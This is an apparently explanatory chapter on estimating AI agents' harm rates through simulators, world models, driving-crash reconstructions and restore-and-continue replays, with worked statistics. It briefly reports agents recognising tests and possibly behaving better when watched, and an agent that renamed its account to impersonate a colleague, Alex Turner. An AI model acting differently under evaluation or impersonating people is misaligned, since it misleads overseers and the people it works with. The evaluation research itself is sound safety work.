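In a simulator, the corrected agent can encounter the situations its own actions create without damaging anything real. The agent chooses actions, the simulator returns an observation after each one, and the evaluator repeats the run many times and counts how many runs are harmful. This is the forward form of g-computation, except that the simulator has to produce everything the agent would see, instead of a few fitted variables.

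A perfect simulator of the clean-up job would give about 280 harmful runs in 10,000 (2.8%), plus or minus 17 or so by chance. The evaluator can usually add enough simulated runs to make the chance error as small as they like. But if the simulator leaves damage after 12% of checks instead of the true 10%, the estimate settles at 2.96% however many runs they add.

### How errors build up over a run

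Imagine the corrected agent working in the real environment and in the simulator side by side, with the same random draws behind its choices. Until the two environments produce different observations, the agent has the same history in both and acts the same way. Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened so far, they differ with a probability of at most ε. Runs that never differ have the same outcome, so over T steps

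|H_simulated − H_true| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ T × ε,

where the final outcome counts as one of the steps.

If a simulator is wrong at 1% of steps, independently, then 1 − 0.99⁶⁶, or about 48%, of 66-step runs contain at least one error, and the estimated harm rate could be off by as much as 48 percentage points. To guarantee an estimate within 0.28 points, a tenth of the corrected agent's rate in the clean-up job, an evaluator would need a simulator that is wrong at no more than about one step in 24,000. The maximum possible error in the estimate is larger still when harm can occur at every step and the evaluator adds it up. An early simulator error can spoil every later step, so the maximum grows roughly with the square of the run's length.

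This bound describes the worst case, and most errors affect the estimate far less. A simulator that leaves damage after 12% of checks has an ε of 2% at that step, but the estimate is off by only 0.02 × 0.08, or 0.16 percentage points, because a damaged system is 8 percentage points more dangerous than a sound one for this agent. Slightly odd wording in a status report may not affect the estimate at all.

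The simulator's error rate per step could also exceed 1%. The bound requires ε to be small on the histories that the corrected agent reaches, but a simulator trained on a log learns mostly from the logged agent's histories. After one mistake, the simulated history may be unlike anything in the log, which makes further mistakes more likely. Errors in the same direction, such as consistently leaving out bad news, also don't average out.

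### Four ways to build the world

| Simulator | Source of the next observation | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed simulator | Rules written by engineers | Situations the engineers left out |
| Learned world model | A model trained on recorded observations | Actions that are rare in the recordings |
| Language model imitating tools | A general model that writes a plausible reply to each command | Facts about the particular system |
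| Simulated user | A model playing a person | People who are distracted, impatient or mistaken |

Many simulators combine these. A programmed simulator can supply knowledge that the log lacks. If the logged agent never checked its target, an engineer who understands the settings file might still work out how often a check leaves damage. A world model trained only on the log would produce an estimate without warning that the log has no data on such checks, as fitted regressions do. Simulation also doesn't remove a hidden common cause. With the unlogged alarm, a model that perfectly reproduces the log still gives 3.1% instead of 2.8%.

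Training on other data can also fill gaps. The self-driving car company Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. The World Model generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can start from a recorded drive and send the car along a different route, where older methods fail because the recording has no views from the new position. They can also simulate tornadoes and elephants, which the company's cars have rarely or never encountered. But Waymo gives no measure of accuracy in its announcement, and it acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable in quality.

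Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes a critic who asks, "Where's the ground truth?" The company Waabi reports a 99.7% realism score for its own simulator, based on how closely a robotaxi's driving there matches its driving on real roads. This test is useful, but most driving is uneventful, so a simulator could score well and still be wrong about most crashes.

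### What if the safety driver had not taken over?

Waymo used simulation to estimate the harm that safety drivers in its test cars had prevented. The drivers took over when a situation looked dangerous, so the real crash record made the software look safer than it would have been alone. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of such driving around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

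For each takeover, the researchers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data, and simulated where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. They first replayed all other road users as recorded. If the simulated car's path overlapped with someone else's, they replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. For example, the software might have slowed for a pedestrian when the safety driver kept going. Without this model, a replayed car behind would run into the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

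More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations added 27. In two of the real contacts, the simulated outcome without a takeover was worse, so the paper counts them as simulated and reports 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Five of the eight most severe were simulated. If the simulations are right, the safety drivers prevented more than half of the contacts the software would have had on its own.

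The total depends on assumptions about how other people would behave. The behaviour model produced a single response to each situation, although real drivers differ in reaction time and attention. In one simulated crash, a driver was going the wrong way down the road at night. The Waymo car braked to a stop, but the researchers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would have kept going, hitting it at 29 mph. If the driver had swerved instead, the result would have been a near miss.

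The order of the two steps also biases the count. The researchers used the behaviour model only after a replay had produced an overlap, so the model could remove contacts but never add them. Suppose the safety driver swerved and another driver gave way in response. In the replay, the other driver still gives way even though the simulated car never swerved, so the event counts as safe. Schwall and colleagues accept that some simulated collisions might not have happened and that some events without simulated contact might have been collisions. They suggest assigning probabilities to a range of human responses instead.

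The simulations also used the software version that was in the car at the time. Results for the newest version would have been more relevant to a company, but Waymo had improved that version using these same takeovers, so the results could have been misleading. Developers of AI agents face the same problem when they test a correction on the incidents that prompted it, because good results may show only that the agent has learned those incidents.

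Later Waymo studies began with crashes between human drivers. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues rebuilt 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the conflict. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo-driven car from behind, as in the original crash.

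These percentages are not harm rates, because the collection contains only cases in which people crashed. It cannot include situations that people handled safely but where the software would have caused a crash. It resembles an agent's log that contains only harmful runs.

### Simulated people

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software with a simulated good driver who is never impaired and always watching the danger. The simulated driver's reaction time varies with the situation, because people respond faster when another vehicle is closing in quickly, and a fixed delay measured in one kind of conflict may be wrong in another. In 16 conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions and the simulated driver prevented 10. The simulated driver starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software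 had chosen, so the comparison tests only the last-second response, much as replaying the second decision of the clean-up job tests only that decision. A difference of two cases in 16 could easily be chance.

*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), from Nuro, another self-driving company, replaces the single assumed response with a range. In one example, a cyclist crosses in front of a car, and the simulation repeats the scene with many different reaction times and braking strengths. Weighted by how common each response is, the results are a 20% chance of an injury, a 30% chance of property damage only and a 50% chance of no collision, so the scene counts as half a collision in the total.

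The researchers tested this on reconstructions of real events, where the outcome was known.

| Source of the events | Real collisions | Predicted, range of responses | Predicted, nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of ordinary driving (82 events) | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |
| Purchased dashcam videos (168 events) | 131 | 78.7 | 141 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first row comes from errors that cancel. The simulation predicted only 12.6 collisions in the 17 events that ended in one, and 4.6 in the 65 near-collisions. Some of this is expected, since the drivers who crashed were probably slower to react than average and the others quicker. But the predicted total then depends on the mix of collisions and near-collisions. The researchers selected these 82 events from a pool of 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions. If the selected events were typical of the pool, the same calculation for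 the whole pool would give about 59 collisions instead of 33. The dashcam collection had far more collisions than near-collisions, and there the prediction was 40% too low.

The team's other results illustrate why replaying people's recorded behaviour is misleading. When Roy-Singh and colleagues ran new driving software on 250,000 miles of old recordings, the simulated car drifted away from the recorded car's position. The replayed drivers couldn't react to this, so they seemed to drive into it aggressively. In one such conflict, the simulated car stopped for no reason during a right turn. The replayed driver kept going, but 91.5% of the modelled drivers would have avoided a collision. However, the models could make people brake but not steer, so the researchers suspect that the models overestimated injuries to cyclists who could have escaped with a slight swerve.

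An agent that works with text may need a simulated user instead of a simulated driver. The choice of simulated user can almost triple the clean-up agent's estimated harm rate, even if the agent and the server stay the same. When the agent asks a person about damage, harm follows in 10% of cases. A simulated person who always answers at once and correctly might reduce this to 2%, the rate for a sound system, and the corrected agent's estimated harm rate would then be 2.0%. If the simulated person always tells the agent to continue, the rate after asking rises to 40% and the estimate to 5.8%.

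Some differences between real and simulated users may appear only over several exchanges, as the user and the model adapt to each other. An evaluator can test a simulated user the same way as the rest of the environment, by pairing it with the logged agent and comparing the results with the log. For the clean-up job, the most informative result to compare is the harm rate after the agent asks about damage, which matters much more than whether the simulated user writes like a real one.

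### OpenAI's simulated tools

Coding agents need more than simulated conversation, because their commands read or change files, databases and online services. Rebuilding all of these exactly may be impossible, so Williams and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, write the likely response to each command.

They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. The agent in these runs was GPT-5.4, and the candidate to replace it was GPT-5.5. The runs were a random sample of those for which the company still had the complete code. The researchers gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

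- the original run, so that it could repeat the recorded reply to an identical command and adapt the reply to a similar one
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually execute commands that needed no outside services
- a searchable collection of commands and replies from other runs
- access to online services that let it read but not change anything

The researchers measured realism by using another instance of GPT-5.4 as a judge. It saw the shared beginning of a run and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all four kinds of help, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so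 they had not deliberately left the judge weak.

Still, the judge may have missed a lot. The real version came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated one from GPT-5.5, so a very perceptive judge might have told them apart by the agent's behaviour, even with perfect simulated tools. The simulator and the judge were also the same model, so they may share blind spots.

Even a perfect judge could not establish whether a simulator estimates harm correctly. Suppose a simulator of the clean-up job always reports a sound system. With the corrected agent, 90% of real runs also have a sound system, so the judge can only guess on those pairs. It identifies the real run in the other 10%, so it mistakes the simulated run for the real one in 45% of all pairs. That is close to the 50% expected from a perfectly realistic simulator, but this simulator omits every damaged system, which lowers the harm rate from 2.8%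 to 2.0%. Rarer harms are even easier to miss. With a perfect judge, a result of 49.5% would still allow a difference in 1% of runs, and many of the misbehaviours that OpenAI tracks in ChatGPT occur in fewer than 0.1% of responses.

A more relevant check compares rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real runs. When researchers put GPT-5.4 back into its own past tasks with simulated tools, it showed misaligned behaviour about as often as it had in the real runs. This is encouraging, but it tests the logged agent, for which the original run is most useful.

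The original run preserves details that would be hard for a simulator to generate, such as a brief network failure. The researchers consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. But they warn that the original run helps less when the new agent takes a substantially different path. For example, if the logged clean-up agent skipped the check, its run contains no reply to a check. The original run can also cause errors later in the simulation. Both agents eventually issue the same clean-up command, and a simulator that copies the recorded status report will show damage in 42% of runs, even though the corrected agent checked first. This gives an estimate of 5.36%, the same as replaying the second decision. To avoid this error, the simulator must identify which recorded replies depended on something the new agent did differently.

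Realism is also meant to keep the agent from noticing that it is in a test. In OpenAI's chat experiments, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional safety and ability tests, the figure was at least 98.9%. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, any estimate of harm would be too low, even if the simulator responded accurately to the agent's actions.

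### A world model trained on agents' logs

Liu and colleagues designed their Autoregressive Diffusion World Model (ADWM) for evaluators who have only a log. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible example remains. ADWM generates observations this way, one at a time. Each observation is 64 numbers instead of text, and an adapter converts these numbers into a form the new agent can process. Other parts of the model predict the score and whether the run has ended. Generating each observation as a whole avoids the errors that can build up when a model writes it word by word, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still carry over from one observation to the next.

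The ADWM experiments used four tasks: answering questions by searching (HotpotQA), text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld), text-based household chores (ALFWorld) and buying products on a mock website (WebShop). Each comparison ranked a set of agents by estimated score and by real score in the task. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they match and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

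| Comparison | Agents | ADWM | Fitted Q-evaluation | Doubly robust | Direct method | Importance sampling | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 | 0.00 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 5 | 0.82 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, version 1 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.00 | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| ALFWorld, version 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.70 | 0.00 |
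| WebShop | 5 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA, two models | 10 | 0.81 | 0.12 | −0.64 | −0.45 | −0.52 | 0.13 |
| Mean | | **0.82** | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.61 | 0.48 |

The direct method here is an outcome model that ignores the new agent's actions, so it can't distinguish between versions of the same model. Liu and colleagues attribute the high self-normalised figures to numerical accidents, because the weights had collapsed onto single runs. ADWM is the only method with a positive correlation in every row.

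The choice of agents makes this test much easier than it appears. Each group of five consists of one trained model and four degraded versions, with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the model's actions replaced by random ones. An evaluator could rank them without a log or a simulator by assuming that more random actions mean a lower score. Judged by the true scores in the paper, this rule matches or beats ADWM in all five single-model comparisons, with an average correlation of 0.95 against ADWM's 0.82. The researchers noticed the same problem in fitted Q-evaluation, whose correlation was about 0.9 everywhere until they removed a feature that automatically gave more random agents lower scores. The ten-agent comparison is somewhat harder because it mixes two trained models. With only five agents, chance can also strongly affect the correlation, and the 95% interval for the first ALFWorld row runs from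 −0.91 to 1.00.

For harm, the estimated levels matter as much as the order, and they were far off. The third ALFWorld model succeeded in 25% of real tasks, but ADWM estimated 79%. Random actions never succeeded, but ADWM estimated 78%. An evaluator who relied on these estimates would think that both usually succeeded and that the trained model was barely better than random actions. The researchers repeated each successful run five times in the training data because successes were rare, which probably contributed to the overestimates. They caution that their correlations measure ranking, not the accuracy of the values.

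### Does the simulated world know what the agent will do next?

Unlike a real environment, ADWM also responds partly to actions that the agent has not yet taken. A real server's reply depends only on what has happened so far. But when ADWM generates an observation, it looks several steps ahead and adjusts the observation to make the new agent's later actions more probable. The agent still sees each observation only after acting, so it gets no advance information.

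The effect is easiest to see with one decision left. In the exact form of the method at its standard strength, ADWM multiplies the probability of each possible observation by

C = Σ_a π_log(a | h) × π_new(a | h),

where h is the history including that observation. This is the probability that the logged agent and the new agent would independently choose the same action next. Correct reweighting would divide each term by π_log(a | h), which leaves Σ_a π_new(a | h) = 1, so no adjustment would be needed.

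In the clean-up job, the two agents agree half the time about a damaged system and 90% of the time about a sound one. After a check, the adjusted share of damaged systems is

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.8%,

instead of 10%. The corrected agent's estimated harm rate is then 2.47% instead of 2.8%, exactly the figure from averaging the matching logged runs without weights. The direction of this error is worrying. A correction usually changes what an agent does in dangerous situations, so those are where the two agents agree least, and the adjustment makes them rarer.

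The paper's appendix contains an invalid proof that the method reproduces the new agent's runs exactly if the learned model is perfect. One step drops the logged agent's probabilities, which leads to the false conclusion that the adjusted probabilities of all runs add up to 1. In the clean-up job, they add up to 0.172, the share of logged runs that match the corrected agent.

In practice, the researchers use a weakened approximation that looks only five steps ahead, so the distortion could be smaller or take another form. When they removed this approximation, the correlation for the WebShop ranking fell from 0.90 to 0.30. That result comes from five versions of one model, and a feature can improve a ranking while making the harm rate less accurate. The adapter also performed worst on WebShop. In a test, its output was matched to the right page about 10% of the time, slightly below the 12.5%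 expected from guessing, so the agent may have known little about the simulated pages it was acting on.

Liu and colleagues compared several versions of ADWM and found no consistent relation between the versions' errors in predicting held-out parts of the log and their errors in evaluating agents, so choosing a simulator by how well it predicts such data would not have helped. They suggest ranking the agents in the simulator first, then doing a small number of real runs with the best agents or those hardest to tell apart.

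## What can be learned by restoring the world and running the agent again?

In *restore and continue*, an evaluator returns the real environment to an earlier state and runs the agent again from there. The actual server, files and programs respond to the agent's commands, so the evaluator doesn't need a simulator to predict their responses. The evaluator can also run the agent many times from the same starting point. The method works only for the parts of the world that the evaluator can restore, and every continuation takes time and money.

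### Continuing one harmful run

Suppose the log contains a clean-up run in which the agent skipped the check, damaged the system, pushed on and caused harm. To find out whether asking a person would have helped, the evaluator can:

1. Return the server and the agent's history to the moment after the status report.
2. Carry out the replacement action (asking a person) and let the agent continue to the end of the job.
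3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, with fresh random choices each time.
4. Return to the same moment, carry out the original action (pushing on), and continue equally often.
5. Subtract one harm rate from the other.

With k continuations of each kind, the harm prevented by replacing action a_t with a′ at step t is

(1/k) Σ_j Y_j(t, a_t) − (1/k) Σ_j Y_j(t, a′).

Out of 1,000 continuations of each kind, about 100 end in harm after asking and 400 after pushing on, so asking lowers the harm rate by 30 percentage points. An evaluator who left out step 4 would compare the 10% with the recorded run, which ended in harm, and credit asking with a 90-point reduction. That figure is too high because the evaluator picked this run for its bad ending, and pushing on from the same state usually doesn't end in harm. The *control continuation* in step 4 shows how much of the improvement would have come from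 a second attempt alone. It also cancels side effects of restoring, such as a dropped connection, if they affect both kinds of continuation equally.

To evaluate a corrected agent instead of a single action, the evaluator lets that agent make every decision after the restore, while the logged agent makes every decision in the control run. If the evaluator replaced one action and then let the logged agent continue, they would be measuring a hybrid of the two agents, as static replay of the first decision does.

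A saved state has to include the memory of running programs as well as the files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only the files are restored, a running program still remembers contents that are no longer on the disk. If only the program's memory is restored, it works on files that have since changed. The agent's context has to match too. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the context and the environment together, and takes the agent's earlier outputs from the log because generating them again could produce a different history.

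Without a saved state, the evaluator can rebuild one by starting from the beginning and rerunning the recorded actions. In Dong and colleagues' tests on coding tasks, this took 14.2 seconds per restore, about half of it spent rerunning the earlier actions. Their system saves only what changed since the previous save and restores in about 2 milliseconds. That speed matters for training, which may need huge numbers of restores, but an evaluator who needs 620 could use the slow method and wait about two and a half hours.

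### Before or after the first mistake

The choice of restore point determines which question the continuations answer.

| Restored to | Logged agent continues | Corrected agent continues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the job | 11.66% | 2.80% | 8.86 points |
| Just after damage | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

Restoring a run to its start gives the total effect of the correction, because the corrected agent can avoid the damage. Restoring it to the moment after the damage shows only how well the corrected agent handles damage that has already happened. The 15 points apply to the 42% of logged runs with damage, so repairing the asking habit alone is worth 6.3 points overall. If the evaluator restored every logged run to its status report and let the corrected agent continue, the harm rate would be 5.36%, the same wrong answer that static replay gives.

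Editing the agent's history doesn't solve this. The evaluator might replace the skipped check in the record with a successful one, but the server would still be damaged. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that such an edit isolates the effect of what the agent sees, with the world held fixed. If the mistake also changed the world, the edit pairs a clean history with a damaged server, a combination that might never occur. They conclude that measuring the total effect requires restoring the run to a point before the mistake, or changing the history and the world together.

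Finding the first mistake can be difficult. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs in full and trace each failure to its origin. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically came much later. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, the model placed the origin before the step people had marked as decisive. The annotations come from one model and could be wrong, but an evaluator who restores the run to the step that looks decisive may well start too late.

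The start of the job is always early enough to restart from, but a later point works equally well if both agents behave identically up to it. For example, a software guard might make the clean-up agent ask whenever the report shows damage. In a log of 10,000 runs, the guard would change only the 2,100 in which the agent pushed on despite damage. The evaluator can rerun those 2,100 from just before the guard steps in and keep the recorded outcomes of the other 7,900. This gives the correct figure of 5.36% for the guarded agent, which still skips most checks.

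### Repairing 62 failed runs

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses restore and continue to test how well models can diagnose failed runs. In a simulated back office of an online shop, small models issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. The environment is deterministic, so Canale and Soulis could rebuild any state by re-executing the recorded actions, and confirm it by checking that every observation matched the original.

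To screen out failures that were just bad luck, the researchers required a model to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. They then continued each failed run five times from its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and kept the run only if at most one continuation succeeded. This left 62 runs with an average of 66 steps.

Thirteen models, including two that had produced some of the failures, each read the complete failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The original model then continued five times from the replacement and, as a control, five times from its original action. xAI's Grok 4.7 gave the best diagnoses. After its replacements, 55.8% of continuations succeeded, 51.3 percentage points more than in the control (95% interval 40 to 63).

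As a control, Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and repeated the original action, and 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without this control, a useless diagnosis would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures. Only 3.5% had succeeded in the selection test, and the difference is probably partly because many of the random steps came earlier, when the model could still read a document it had missed. Choosing runs for their poor results in that test also made them look less likely to succeed than they were.

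One example shows why the control has to start at the same step as the change being tested. A model sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43 of a 44-step run. Seven of the diagnosing models rewrote the email, and all five continuations succeeded each time, compared with one of five in the control. Another diagnosing model changed the refund at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five in the control. In the control from step 42, the original model could write a new email, while in the control from step 43, the faulty email was sent again.

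The experiment hardly separates the 13 models. Their effects ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 points, but none of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about four of the 78 would look significant by chance even if all the models were equally good. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest score, which rose to 47.4 points when the model could reason for longer.

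A successful repair doesn't identify the original cause. If a model fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an evaluator could repair the run at either step. The effect on these 62 runs also doesn't give a failure rate, because the researchers selected them from 792 first attempts, and a correction that repairs failed runs might also spoil some that went well. To measure a corrected agent's harm rate, an evaluator has to rerun a fair sample of all jobs, including the harmless ones.

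### When identical snapshots behave differently

The rebuilt states in the shop were easy to verify because nothing in that environment was random. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested an environment where tool calls sometimes fail. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference after a restore had to come from the environment. At 24 points they saved the state, restored it, and compared the continuation with the live run.

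| How they recovered the state | Differed from live run, 5% of tool calls fail | Differed from live run, 20% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Re-executed the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored the snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored the snapshot and the random-number position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The restored snapshots were identical to the originals, but the snapshots didn't include the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Programs usually take random numbers from a long fixed sequence, determined by a starting number called the *seed*. The live run had already used part of its sequence. The restored copy had the same seed but began at a different position, so different tool calls failed.

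Comparing restored copies with one another, a common check, would have missed this error. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed at all 24 points because they all began at the same wrong position. Only a comparison with the live run, or with a state rebuilt from the recorded steps, revealed the error. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the script retried failed calls and always ended with the same grade. Nobody has measured how much such differences would affect a language model, which might give up or try something dangerous after a failed call.

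Copies that share a seed cause a second problem. If the same tool calls fail in all five continuations because of the shared seed, the evaluator has only one sample of the environment's randomness.

In another environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copying back the database files silently failed until they also cleared a copy held in memory. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, audited their own restores and found no mismatch in 20,480 attempts on one task, which puts the mismatch rate for that task below 0.015% with 95% confidence. But the audit covers only the parts of the state they listed, and such a list can easily be incomplete, as the random-number position shows.

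### Matching steps or matching rates

Restored runs can match live runs step by step or only as a group. Matching as a group is enough for estimating a rate, so the restored runs may differ from the live ones at every step as long as harm is equally common in both. Meng and colleagues bound the remaining error. If imperfect restoring shifts the probabilities of whole continuations by at most δ in total, each harm rate is off by at most δ and the difference between two rates by at most 2δ. A δ of 1% would hardly matter for the 8.86-point gap between the clean-up agents, but it could move the corrected agent's rate from 2.8% to 1.8% or 3.8%.

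Step-by-step matching can expose an error with a handful of runs, but comparing harm rates takes many more. If the evaluator restores the logged clean-up agent to the start and reruns it 1,000 times, the harm rate should be near 11.66%, but chance can move it by 2 percentage points either way.

Rerunning an agent may not reproduce its responses exactly when a company runs the model on its own servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to such a model, and none of the four comparable pairs of responses matched. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 responses. The hosted sample is tiny and its responses were sampled with randomness, but even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical responses. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replays social-deduction games with reworded speeches. Because of this variation, it also replays each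 saved point without rewording to measure how much the model's choices vary by themselves.

Another approach is to remove the randomness from the environment. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze the versions of all software packages and replayed recorded replies from websites. They also ran the correct solution to each coding task three times and kept the task only if the tests gave the same results each time. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. Three runs are a weak filter, because a test that gives the wrong result one time in ten would still give the same result in all three runs 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³).

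Filtering out unstable tasks is reasonable for training, which was their purpose, but it can bias an estimate of harm. Williams and colleagues noted that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so the removed tasks may be among the most dangerous.

### How many runs are enough?

The number of live runs needed doesn't grow exponentially with the length of a run, whereas the number of logged runs can. For ten clean-up jobs in a row, 27 live runs can be as informative as 231 million logged ones. Each live run of ten jobs takes about ten times the resources of a single job.

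To compare the two clean-up agents, the evaluator needs enough runs for the difference in harm rates to stand out from chance. With n runs of each agent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.1166 × 0.8834 + 0.028 × 0.972) ÷ n] = √(0.130 ÷ n).

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Setting the difference, 0.0886, equal to 2.8 × √(0.130 ÷ n) gives n ≈ 130 runs of each agent. The usual test computes the standard error as if both agents had the same harm rate, which raises the requirement to about 133. The corrected agent would have only about four harmful runs in that sample, so a cautious evaluator would use an exact test and plan for about 155.

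Comparing two good corrections is much harder. Distinguishing a harm rate of 2.8% from one of 2.0% takes about 5,700 runs of each agent.

If no run ends in harm, the evaluator can still state an upper limit. An agent with harm rate p gets through n independent runs without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3 ÷ n. No harm in 300 runs therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless runs. A single harmful run among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

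These numbers apply only if the runs are independent. Continuing 30 jobs ten times each gives less information than running 300 different jobs, because some jobs are more dangerous than others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp allowed for this when planning a study they have not yet run. For each version of the history, they plan 864 continuations from 288 saved states, which they expect to give as much information as 400 to 550 independent ones.

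### Giving both agents the same luck

An evaluator can reduce the number of runs by using the same random draws for both agents. For any two outcomes,

Var(Y_log − Y_cor) = Var(Y_log) + Var(Y_cor) − 2 Cov(Y_log, Y_cor).

The covariance is positive if the two agents tend to cause harm under the same draws. Each agent's own harm rate stays the same.

In the clean-up job, suppose the system ends up damaged if a random number u between 0 and 1 is below 0.1 after a check, or below 0.5 after a skip. A second number decides in the same way whether harm follows. If both agents' runs use the same two numbers, the corrected agent causes harm only when the logged agent does too. Sharing the numbers reduces the variance of the difference in harm from 0.130 to 0.081, so about 81 pairs of runs give the same precision as 130 pairs without sharing.

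Each draw has to stay attached to the same event in both runs. If the corrected agent makes an extra tool call that uses up a random number, every later draw shifts by one and the benefit may disappear. The covariance can also be negative, which makes the comparison noisier, so Meng and colleagues measure it on trial runs before choosing how to share the draws.

A shared history makes two runs easier to compare, even when their later draws are independent. Li and colleagues compared coding runs with alternative continuations that branched off from them. Among runs of the same task that branched at a similar point, the outcomes of the original and the alternative had an average covariance of 0.128 late in training, out of a possible maximum of 0.25. Such pairs are useful for judging individual decisions, but pairs that branch after the first mistake leave out part of the correction's effect.

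### Replaying a random selection of steps

A log of 10,000 runs with 66 steps each contains 660,000 decisions, too many to replay. If the evaluator replayed only the decisions that look dangerous, their average effect wouldn't apply to the rest. Meng and colleagues faced this problem when training agents to search for evidence and answer questions. They predicted the effect of every decision, replayed a random sample drawn with known probabilities, and used the results to correct the predictions.

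Let d be the predicted effect of a decision, q the probability of replaying it, and S = 1 if the evaluator does replay it and 0 otherwise. D is the difference between the two continuations. The estimate for that decision is

d + (S ÷ q) × (D − d).

This is a doubly robust estimator. Because the evaluator chose the probabilities and knows them exactly, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are wrong. The predictor must not be trained on the replays it is about to receive, and q in the formula must be the probability actually used.

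Suppose the predictor estimates that asking would have prevented harm in 20% of the 2,100 clean-up runs in which the agent continued despite damage, but the true figure is 30%. The evaluator replays each run with probability 0.1, or about 210 runs. The average effect in these replays is 10 percentage points above the prediction, so the correction raises the estimate from 20% to 30%.

Meng and colleagues derive the variance for one decision, where Δ is the true effect:

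Var(D) ÷ q + (1 ÷ q − 1) × (d − Δ)².

With independent draws, the two terms here are 3.30 and 0.09, so the standard error for the 2,100 runs is about 4.0 percentage points. A perfect predictor would remove only the second term. Sharing the random draws would help much more, lowering the first term to 2.10 and the standard error to about 3.2 points.

The probability of replay can differ between decisions, so the evaluator can replay risky or unpredictable ones more often. In an artificial task with 2,000 decisions whose exact effects were known, the predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116. Random replays reduced this to 0.065 with equal probabilities and 0.067 with probabilities adapted for training. Those errors are for averages over 256 repetitions of the whole procedure, so a single round of replays would be much less accurate for any one decision.

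The effects of single decisions don't add up to the effect of a corrected agent. To estimate the corrected agent's harm rate, the evaluator can apply the same formula to whole jobs, using a model's prediction for every job and a full run of the corrected agent for a random few. In the clean-up example, this is no better than averaging those few runs, because all jobs look alike at the start. The method helps when dangerous jobs can be recognized from their starting situation.

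### What stays changed

Restoring an agent's memory does not undo what the agent did to the outside world. In one run described by Wang, Wen and colleagues, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. If an evaluator restored only the agent, the company's user directory would still be wrong when the agent started again. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment may also pay a second time, in which case the evaluation itself would do harm.

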